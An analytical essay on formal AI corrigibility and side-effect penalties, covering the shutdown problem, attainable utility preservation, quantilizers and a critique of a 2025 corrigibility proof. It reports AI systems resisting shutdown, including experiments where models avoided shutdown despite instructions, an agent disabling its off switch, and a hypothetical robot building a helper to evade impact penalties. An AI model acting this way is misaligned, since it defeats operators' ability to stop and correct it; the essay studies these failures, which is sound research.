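In 2021 Holtman published an online survey of the many meanings of corrigibility and cited the 2019 paper as progress on the original requirements. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, replied that he had not read the 2019 paper but would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, who was working on theorems about power-seeking, had read about six pages of it and agreed with Yudkowsky.

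Turner's main complaint was that Holtman called an agent corrigible after proving only that it had a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. He argued that the paper, taken at face value, offered a way to guarantee that any advanced agent, whatever its goal, would not resist being turned off, which would be a breakthrough. He also objected to the word "superintelligent" for a simulated agent that computes the best policy in a toy world.

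The criticism puzzled Holtman because the paper followed the usual pattern of introducing a term, defining it through six properties and proving that they hold under stated conditions, one of which was in the abstract. Mathematicians often use a word both in its everyday sense and as shorthand for a definition, and trust readers to tell them apart. Holtman suspected that the critics had "utopian" hopes for mathematics and would be disappointed by any theorem with boundary conditions. The method was meant to lower a risk that nobody could reduce to zero.

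Turner was right about the abstract's wording. Holtman's defence works only if the reader has the formal definition, which the abstract omits. The abstract opens with the everyday meaning, that a corrigible agent "will not resist attempts by authorized parties" to change its goals. In the next sentence, Holtman promises a layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". A reader who combines the two sentences will take them as a prediction about the agent's behaviour, as Turner did.

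Turner paraphrased the abstract, inserting the words "significantly increases the probability that" before the claim that agents will not resist. Holtman then accepted this as the intended message. It is a weaker claim than the printed one, and the theorem does not establish it either, since Holtman proves exact behaviour under exact constraints and does not estimate a probability for any real system.

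Holtman did better on the substance, answering Turner's example with sensible safety engineering. Turner asked how an agent whose off switch is a single signal, 0 or 1, could tell a world where people press the button from one where a rock falls on it. Holtman replied that it doesn't have to, because the layer should stop the agent whatever pressed the button. He argued that no learned system for telling people from rocks would be reliable in every emergency, and that an accidental stop is usually only an inconvenience.

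It does not answer the broader worry behind the example, that nobody knows how to make an advanced agent's goals refer reliably to particular things in the world. A button can be implemented as a wire, but the concept "new petrol car" can't. Turner said he had not seen the paper acknowledge this. Holtman does mention, a little further on than Turner had probably read, that something built to look like a car could fool the agent's sensors, but calls the problem important and sets it aside. Turner's objection therefore applies to the abstract, which does not mention the problem, but not to the paper as a whole.

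Holtman was also right that some of the criticism was too demanding. Turner wanted corrigibility to mean that an agent understands it may be flawed and defers to people for that reason, but he admitted that he would not know how to begin formalising this. It is unfair to fault a theorem for not proving a property that nobody can yet formalise, though it is reasonable to ask that the abstract not imply such a proof.

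Turner suggested a remedy from his own work, where he wrote "POWER" in capitals for the quantity he defined and "power" in lower case for the ordinary idea. He could then prove things about POWER and argue separately that it was a reasonable stand-in for power. Holtman refused to do the same. He thought capitals were too far from normal mathematical writing, though he said that might depend on the audience, and he expected people who thought the definition missed the real meaning to complain whatever the typeface.

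The proposal is better than Holtman allowed, because an author who follows it has to notice each step from the theorem to a claim about the world. "Adds CORRIGIBILITY to arbitrarily advanced agents" would at least have made readers ask what the capitals meant. But capitals only show that the word has a definition. Readers would have learned much more from a sentence that named the two properties Holtman proved and the assumptions behind the others.

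Holtman had assumed in 2019 that safety researchers would connect the word with the 2015 list, but found out later that year that they used it in many different ways. Holtman therefore avoided the word as far as possible in later technical papers. The abstract of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which appeared before the argument with Turner, describes this kind of result much better. It says that a similar layer will "partially, and sometimes fully, suppress" an agent's incentive to manipulate the people who update its goals.

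### The target moves

Other researchers kept redefining corrigibility. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), count a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one of Carey and Everitt's stricter definitions, under which the agent must ensure that people order a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than good. The 2015 requirements, by contrast, rule out any incentive to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. The 2024 paper still describes corrigibility as an open problem, five years after Holtman's abstract.

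In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He drops the conditions about repairs and subagents, and his theorems show why even the remaining conditions are hard to meet.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

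- its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button;
- if it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
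- it prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

If an agent like this prefers one outcome over the other, it will reliably try to cause or prevent the button press accordingly.

The first theorem does not cover an agent that has no preference about being shut down. The second shows that such indifference is unlikely if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent about at most six of them, so in at least 30 it cares whether it is shut down. The third theorem shows that an agent even slightly willing to wait for larger gains will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal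 now to influence the shutdown button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

In an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley wrote that the theorems "show" that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to manipulate the button. Thornley changed "show" to "suggest" in the published abstract. The change is small but correct, because the theorems prove only what follows from certain preferences. Thornley uses examples like the fact-finder to argue separately about how often useful agents will have those preferences.

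These results do not contradict Holtman's. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's correction violate the first condition because their preferences change with the options available. He says this approach "shows some promise" despite the problems found in 2015, but he is more interested in agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time.

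Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proofs but questions what they imply about catastrophe. People often argue that we could just turn off a dangerous AI, and researchers cite shutdown theorems in reply. Thorstad argues that it is enough, for the purposes of this debate, if an agent doesn't try to prevent shutdown requests and obeys them when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm may be right to encourage one.

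| | When must the agent shut down? | May it try to bring shutdown about? | What else must it keep in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | When the button is pressed | No | Subagents must obey too |
| Holtman | When the button is pressed | No | Subagents, and the equipment shutdown needs |
| Thornley | When the button is pressed | No | Nothing |
| Thorstad | When asked, if carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe | Yes | Nothing |

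Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request changes the agent's beliefs because it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to tampering with the button after they have told it to stop, so Thornley's third condition fails.

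Experiments give this some support. Thorstad describes tests in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models that they would be shut down partway through a series of maths problems. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. No lives were at stake in these tests, so they can't show what these models would do in a catastrophe.

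Thornley anticipates part of the objection. He doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a general enough and strong enough aversion to button-tampering, because they predict the behaviour of AI systems so poorly. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that nobody has shown that it would be.

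Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish it. But his agent listens because it cares what people want, so Carey's objection to the off-switch game also applies here. A robot that is mistaken about what people want can ignore an order to stop. Thorstad's target is also very narrow, since an agent could meet it and still resist every attempt to shut it down over a lesser disaster, such as an accident that killed a thousand people. That target suits his question about existential risk, but few operators would call such an agent corrigible.

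## Impact measures: what the penalties guarantee

Even a corrigible agent can do damage before anyone stops it. A designer can tell a robot to cross a room but can't list everything it should leave alone on the way, and an agent that maximises its reward has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. Impact measures add one general penalty for changing the world, which is meant to make the robot walk round a vase even if the designer never mentioned it.

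### The price of a vase

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging an agent for the options it destroys. Write R(*x*; *s*) for how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version this is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state *x* instead of a baseline state *b* is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

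*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0).

The agent receives its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets how much impact matters.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for crossing the room and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes four. Without a penalty, the direct route is worth 8 and the detour 6, so the robot breaks the vase. Each position in the room corresponds to two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Breaking the vase makes the intact states, half of the total, permanently unreachable, so *d* is 1/2. With β = 10, the penalty is 5 and the direct route is worth 3, so the robot takes the detour. With β below 4, it would still break the vase.

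If the vase blocks the only way across, the robot breaks it even with β = 10, because it gets 3 for crossing and 0 for staying put. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, since an agent must break some eggs to make an omelette. But it also means that an agent will do any amount of damage if the reward is large enough.

Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), replaces states with goals. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn on the *i*th of these after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

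PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent receives R(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY/SCALE, where SCALE is usually the sum of the Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅). Take two auxiliary goals that are each worth 10 to the robot, one of which needs an intact vase. Breaking the vase gives a penalty of |0 − 10| + |10 − 10| = 10 and a scale of 20, so with λ = 10 the robot again loses 5.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be shut down can improve its prospects on almost every goal by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

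### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline, and the obvious choices cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken in that world.

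The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but it has its own flaws. Krakovna and colleagues note that when an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner discussed an agent that opens a door on its way out and lets in a wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent is penalized for closing the door. Turner said he did not yet know of a clean solution.

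### What the theorems cover

Krakovna and colleagues prove three propositions relating different definitions of reachability. For example, the discounted version approaches the simple yes-or-no version as the discount factor approaches 1. None of the propositions describes what an agent will do. The paper says it does not offer a complete solution and asks for theoretical work on the incentives that impact penalties create. Its abstract presents the evidence as gridworld experiments, so it hardly overstates the results.

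Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the AUP reward converges, meaning that the agent's estimates eventually settle down, and that rescaling the rewards makes no important difference. Convergence doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, as their own experiments show. They tested several agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five, a relative reachability agent passed three, and an ordinary Q-learner passed two. The AUP agent that learned by Q-learning, the kind of agent the theorem covers, passed four and failed the fifth by disabling its off switch.

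The penalty failed because it compared disabling the off switch with waiting for only one step. An agent that waits now can still disable the switch on the next step, so waiting barely reduces its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, and the penalty for disabling the switch is small. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal and the discount factor is 0.996, the penalty is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down.

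In the abstract, Turner and colleagues write that the approach "induces conservative, effective behavior" even with random auxiliary goals. They illustrate the problem with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, but do not mention that their evidence comes from gridworlds. They also had no theorem explaining why preserving random goals should protect the things people care about. Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he had "no idea" of the formal answer, only the intuition that abilities tend to increase and decrease together. His search for a formal answer led to his power-seeking theorems.

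The gridworld experiments also provide little evidence about whether a designer could choose the right penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each penalty in each world, keeping the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. This is a fair way to find out whether any setting works, but a designer who could compute that measure would not need an impact penalty.

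### A larger test

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Its creators, Wainwright and Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress random game screens into one number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The side effect they measured was damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

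| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. A cruder penalty for every changed cell reduced side effects more in the second and fourth tasks, but in the third its agent usually wandered and earned no reward. The main comparison tested agents in the same environments they had trained in. Some findings were hard to explain, such as four or eight auxiliary goals working worse than one, the opposite of what the gridworlds had suggested.

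The paper's only proposition is that if the agent can get with certainty from one state to another and back, each way within *k* steps, then the most it could earn on any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ*ᵏ*)/(1 − γ). With the experiments' discount factor of 0.97 and *k* = 5, the limit is 4.7 out of a possible 33.3. So AUP's penalty is small for an action that the agent can quickly undo. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues cite this result for the claim that AUP penalises actions "in proportion to irreversibility". That claim is too strong, because the proposition sets no minimum penalty for irreversible actions, and an irreversible action that affects none of the auxiliary goals receives no penalty.

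The abstract of "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" is more careful. It states that the environments are based on Conway's Game of Life and claims only that the agent avoids "many side effects". The paper also warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

### The helper that pays no penalty

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem on safe interruptibility, found a more basic problem with both penalties. They measure what the agent itself could do, so the agent may be able to avoid them by building another agent.

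In one of his examples, a robot earns a reward of 1 when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor give any robot that enters one the power to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. To keep the robot away from them, the designers add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this goal has a reward of 100 and γ is 0.9. Two moves from an alcove, the robot could earn 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9 from the auxiliary goal, and one move closer it could earn 81. The penalty for that move is the difference, 8.1, which is far more than the reward for the blue button. The penalty therefore keeps the robot out of the alcoves, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from an alcove.

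Armstrong then leaves some spare parts within the robot's reach.

1. The robot assembles a helper without moving any closer to an alcove or further away. Its own route to the red button is as long as before, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to press the blue button by any means and switches it on. The robot could still walk to the alcove if it wanted to, so this is free too.
3. From then on the robot does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares doing nothing with doing nothing, and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.
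4. The helper walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it, and the robot collects its reward.

This is the robot's best plan whenever the corridor is long enough that building the helper is quicker than walking. The trick is harder if the penalty compares the world with one where the robot never acted, because the helper then has to leave the robot's prospects on the auxiliary goals roughly unchanged. But the helper can still gain powers that the robot would have been penalized for gaining itself. Armstrong concluded that relative reachability still mostly works under this baseline, because its purpose is to keep options open, but that AUP loses most of its power to limit what the agent can do.

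The example doesn't contradict any theorem. Q-learning on the AUP reward would still converge in Armstrong's corridor, possibly to the policy of building the helper. But the example does contradict the informal claim that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will behave conservatively. Krakovna and colleagues had been more cautious, warning that there might be bad incentives they had not considered.

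Turner welcomed the argument and called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. He also noted that Armstrong had quietly expanded what the robot could do, since none of the test gridworlds contained parts for building robots. Another reader doubted that the helper would be as free if the set of auxiliary goals were richer, because building a powerful general agent might change the robot's prospects on all of them. Armstrong replied that the robot needs to find only one way of building a helper that leaves those prospects unchanged. He thought a superintelligent agent could do so in most situations, partly because nobody had proved it impossible. This claim is also informal, and his examples show only that the loophole exists.

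The obvious repair is to penalise changes in how well anyone achieves the auxiliary goals. That might give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at achieving them, because the formula does not distinguish people from helpers.

Turner, who invented AUP, became less hopeful about it. On AXRP he said that people should not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible, which is relevant to a 2025 proof of corrigibility that uses AUP as a component. He also expected competition to push companies into allowing their systems more and more impact. In 2022, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" and wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier, though he was still pleased with the SafeLife result.

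### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have recently tried similar penalties on agents in which a language model chooses the actions. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the side effects of such agents still concerns evaluation. The closest descendant of AUP is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces the auxiliary goals with scores that smaller models give to each proposed action. The penalty is how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. Its weight, λ, rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one.

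Unlike the earlier papers, this one has a theorem about harm. If λ starts at 0, the average loss over *n* steps is at most α + (*L*/η + 1)/*n*. Here α is the operator's target, η controls how fast λ changes, and *L* is a value of λ high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the operator sees every loss. The smaller models' scores need not be related to harm, as long as they always distinguish the default from every other action. The guarantee comes from the harmless default, and the quality of the scores mainly affects how much useful work the agent does.

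In a text-based game with a 10 per cent target, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent over 100 steps. The experiment used η = 0.1, so if *L* were 1, the theorem would allow a rate of 21 per cent after 100 steps, well above the agent's actual rate. In a coding test, where weaker models reviewed a stronger agent's work, the rate of harmful outcomes stayed within four percentage points of every target. Overman and Bayati correctly claim "no distributional assumptions" in their abstract, but they leave out the harmless default and the visible losses. They do say in their conclusion that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, where one disaster in a million steps would barely change the average.

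Impact measures were meant to make it unnecessary to list harms in advance. Other recent penalties have been useful, but they cover only harms that somebody has listed. In *RLVP* (2026), training with penalties for breaking checkable rules, such as a rule to read a record before changing it, cut harmful actions about sixfold in one test. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where agents do each other favours at the expense of an absent team, a penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, partly because the agents did fewer favours altogether.

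### A bound with its assumption in view

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits harm without measuring impact at all. It starts from a *base distribution* over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.001, it picks from the best thousandth. An action in that group becomes at most 1,000 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So for any cost that is never negative,

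expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof requires nothing else, and the quantilizer does not need access to the cost function. The important assumption appears explicitly on the right-hand side of the formula, so anyone who uses the theorem has to say how dangerous the base distribution is.

They also have to count the actions. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per action and *q* is 0.001, the bound is one in a thousand per action. Over 1,000 independent actions, that allows a chance of disaster of up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The base distribution's own risk over those actions is about 0.1 per cent. Choosing a whole plan of 1,000 actions at once doesn't help, because dividing that 0.1 per cent by *q* gives a bound of almost 1.

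Taylor's title calls quantilizers "a safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", and the last three words limit the scope of the claim. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes the abstract, which begins with the danger of a utility function that leaves out something the operators care about. Later summaries were looser. *Explained simply quantilizers* calls the chance of a quantilizer doing something extreme "miniscule", but whether that is true depends entirely on the base distribution, *q* and how often the quantilizer acts.

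The condition that costs are never negative is easier to overlook. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where the score may leave out harms but not benefits. People often take precautions whose benefits the score leaves out, such as checking a valve twice. If these precautions score slightly worse than quicker actions, a quantilizer may never choose them, and the theorem doesn't limit the resulting loss unless someone counts it as a cost.

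## A 2025 proof of corrigibility checked against its abstract

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a five-part reward designed to meet the conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. One part is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner had given up on by 2022 as a safeguard for very capable agents.

In the July 2025 abstract, Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the work "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". In November he changed this to "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which he kept in the version that a machine ethics workshop published in February 2026. The newer wording is better because it names the game and no longer suggests that someone could build the agent now. But "complete" is a strong word, and four other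 phrases in the abstract claim more than the theorems prove. Nayebi writes that the guarantees are "multi-step" and hold if the agent has learned each part of its reward to a "mean-squared error" of ε. He adds that the probability of violating any safety property is then "bounded" and that the agent still ensures "net human benefit".

Anyone can check these phrases with school algebra, and the February version keeps all the conditions that matter.

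### Five rewards in one sum

The setting is Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game with messages added. The agent has the same three options in each round, and when it waits, it proposes an action for the person to approve or refuse.

| Part | What it pays |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be had the agent done nothing, and as little as −1 otherwise |
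| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false |
| U₄, low impact | 0 for no impact and as little as −1 otherwise, using an AUP penalty averaged over the auxiliary goals |
| U₅, the task | Between −*B* and *B* |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is larger than the next. The weights must also leave three positive margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅
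- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅
- Δ₃ = |*c*|α₄ − 2*B*α₅

Here *c* is the mildest nonzero impact penalty. If *B* is 1 and *c* is −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 suffice, with margins of 1, 5 and 0.5.

Theorem 1 covers a single round. Every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no impact penalty, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof shows that replacing a bad choice with a good one always raises the total utility. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 2 × 10 = 20 from U₁ and loses at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from the other parts, so acting is never optimal. The same argument works for lies, where the swap gains 12 and loses at most 7, and for impact, where it gains at least 2.5 and loses at most 2.

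U₁ is the same reward that the storeroom robot received. Nayebi's agent is more useful, because it attaches a proposal to each wait and carries it out once the person agrees. Still, it defers because the largest term in its reward is for deferring. This is a sensible design, and it has an advantage over the original off-switch game, where the robot stops waiting if the person makes too many mistakes. Nayebi points out that his agent waits however irrational the person is, and whatever each of them can see. But the hard part is now building an agent that maximises this particular sum, and Theorem 1 assumes such an agent.

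The proof also assumes that some truthful message has zero impact, because Nayebi shows that an optimal agent has no impact penalty by comparing it with an agent that picks such a message. There may be no such message if the approved action itself changes something that the auxiliary goals measure. Since U₄ outranks the task, the agent would then choose the truthful message with the least expected impact, which might be the one most likely to discourage the person from approving useful work.

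### Is it still a single reward?

Nayebi introduces the five parts to get around an impossibility result, his Proposition 1, which states that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In his blog post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he concludes that "scalar reward makes full corrigibility impossible" and that designers should combine the parts "lexicographically, not merely linearly". In a *lexicographic* ordering, no gain on a lower priority can make up for any loss on a higher one.

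But a weighted sum is a single reward. In the February version, Nayebi acknowledges that the parts are "linearly combined" and argues that the gaps between the weights have the same effect as a strict ordering. This is true within one round, because the task reward can't exceed *B*. But his result avoids Proposition 1 because the off-switch game lacks an action used in that proposition's proof, not because of the ordering he credits. The action permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a number more than twice as large as any honest reward. An agent maximising Nayebi's weighted sum would also take that action if it were available and the agent cared enough about later rounds.

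*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a utility that actually gives shutdown commands strict priority over every other task. But a reader of Nayebi's post objected that an agent with strict priorities would in practice think only about the first, since it could nearly always find some slight improvement there. A weighted sum avoids this problem because a small enough improvement in deference is worth less than a large improvement in task performance.

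### Average error and worst-case error

Real agents would have to learn the five parts from data, and their estimates would be wrong in places. A standard measure of how well a model has learned is the *mean-squared error*, the average of the squared mistakes over the situations in the data. Developers can measure it on a test set.

Neither theorem about learned rewards uses it. Theorem 2 (one round) and Theorem 3 (many rounds) both assume that the estimated total reward is within ε_model of the true one on *every* possible history. This assumption bounds the worst-case error, which can be large even when the average error is small.

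Suppose the agent acts without approval in only one of every 10,000 histories in the training data. The estimate of U₁ is +3 instead of −1 in those histories and exact in all the others. The mean-squared error is then 4²/10,000 = 0.0016, which looks excellent. But with the weights above, the agent expects 30 from U₁ if it acts without approval and 10 if it waits. The switch, impact and task parts can offset at most 14 of that 20-point difference, so the agent acts without approval every time. An agent that maximises an estimate tends to choose actions whose value the estimate exaggerates, and in this example those actions were too rare in the data to raise the average error much.

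If every history has at least some probability *p* in the data, a limit on the average error also limits the worst-case error. No single error can exceed √(mean-squared error/*p*). In a toy game with a hundred equally likely histories, a mean-squared error of 0.0016 limits the worst error to 0.4. An agent that reads and writes text has so many possible histories that *p* must be tiny, which makes the limit useless.

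With the stronger assumption, Theorem 2 is a good result. Write ε_ctrl for how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal. The probability that the agent acts unasked, switches itself off, lies or has an impact penalty is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

With the example weights, the first factor is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If planning is perfect and no estimate is off by more than 0.001, the agent fails at most 1.3 per cent of the time. The abstract would be accurate about one round if "worst-case error" replaced "mean-squared error". The change would also make the abstract less attractive, because nobody can measure worst-case error by testing a sample.

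### How far ahead the agent can look

An agent that plays many rounds might accept a penalty now for the sake of larger rewards later. Theorem 3 deals with this by requiring each of the three margins to exceed

ε₀ = 2*B*_max × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and *B*_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅ is the largest reward possible in a round. The quantity ε₀ is the most that all later rounds could be worth to an agent that misbehaves now, if misbehaving turned every one of them from the worst possible into the best.

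In the appendix to the longer version of the paper, Nayebi writes that weights satisfying all three conditions exist whenever γ is below a limit that depends on *c* and is at best 1/3. He gets this by asking whether raising one weight increases its margin faster than it increases ε₀. But the weights have to stay in order, so raising α₄ pushes up the three above it as well. Taken together, the conditions are much stricter:

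1. No impact penalty is larger than 1, so Δ₃ is less than α₄. If Δ₃ exceeds ε₀, so does α₄.
2. α₃ and α₂ are larger than α₄, so they exceed ε₀ too.
3. If Δ₁ exceeds ε₀, then 2α₁ is more than 2α₃ + α₄ + ε₀, which is more than 4ε₀. So α₁ exceeds 2ε₀.
4. Adding these up, *B*_max is more than 5ε₀. But ε₀ is 2*B*_max × γ/(1 − γ), so ε₀ is more than 10ε₀ × γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by ε₀ gives 1 − γ > 10γ, or γ < 1/11.

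The discount factor γ therefore has to be below about 0.091, whereas researchers commonly set it at 0.9 or higher. At 0.09, a reward in the next round is worth 9 per cent of the same reward now, and one in the round after that is worth less than 1 per cent. Theorem 3 covers many rounds, but only for an agent that gives almost no weight to rewards after the current round.

Even a limit of 1/11 on γ is too high, because it assumes that every impact penalty is either 0 or 1. Nayebi averages the penalty over the auxiliary goals, so with ten yes-or-no goals, changing one adds a penalty of only 0.1. The same steps then require γ to be below about 0.011. With the weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the limit is about 0.0085.

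For larger discount factors, Nayebi recommends *reward clipping* in the appendix, which limits every reward to between −*K* and *K* for some cap *K*. Clipping reduces ε₀ to 2*K* × γ/(1 − γ). But the margins are differences between rewards in a single round, so clipping also limits them to at most 2*K*. They can then exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/2, so clipping can't help at a discount factor of 1/2 or above, where Nayebi says it is needed.

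The restriction may be deliberate rather than just a weakness of the proof. In the discussion under *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi told the reader who had raised the problem of strict priorities that the four safety parts are "local one-step tests". The agent can score full marks on them in each round by waiting, whatever it expects to happen later, and only the task gives it a reason to plan ahead. The reader agreed that the formalism did what was wanted, but said the challenge would be getting a real AI to be short-sighted about the safety parts in the right way.

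Nayebi's reply contains the idea for a better theorem than the one he published. If the agent could always get the maximum safety score, misbehaving now could improve only its later task rewards, by at most 2*B*α₅/(1 − γ) in total. For any discount factor below 1, a small enough α₅ would then keep an optimal agent corrigible. With γ = 0.99, *B* = 1 and *c* = −0.5, α₄ would have to be more than 400 times α₅, which is lopsided but possible.

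Theorem 3 leaves unclear whether an agent that has been switched off keeps collecting the +1 for waiting. If it does not, the agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds. The current operator will switch the agent off if it waits, but a more trusting colleague takes over in the next round and will approve everything. Leaving the task aside, the agent loses less than 4α₁ in penalties by acting unasked now, and gains about 5.5α₁ by staying on and waiting in each of the other nine rounds. So it acts, for the same reason that agents resisted shutdown in the first place. A designer could fix this by giving the agent as much reward after shutdown as before, but that would need a new theorem.

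Theorem 3 also covers agents that create other agents. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent might build machines nobody can stop. Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new one inherits the same five rewards, so he assumes this inheritance instead of proving it. He says so in the definition, but the abstract has only the phrase "self-spawning agents".

### A bound in the billions

If all these conditions hold, the probability that the agent fails at least once in *T* rounds is at most

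ε_γ × *C*_Δ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)).

Here ε_γ combines the planning error with the worst-case learning error, and *C*_Δ is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins. One line of the derivation does not follow as written, because Nayebi first subtracts all of ε₀ and then subtracts it only in proportion to the probability of failure. The second version is right because later rounds can differ only if the agent misbehaved, so the formula still holds.

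The last factor is the problem because every term after the first is larger than 1, and a small discount factor γ makes the terms grow very quickly. With γ = 0.09 and ten rounds, the largest term is 1/0.09⁹, about 2.58 billion, and the sum is about 2.84 billion. A larger γ would shrink the sum, but the margins rule that out.

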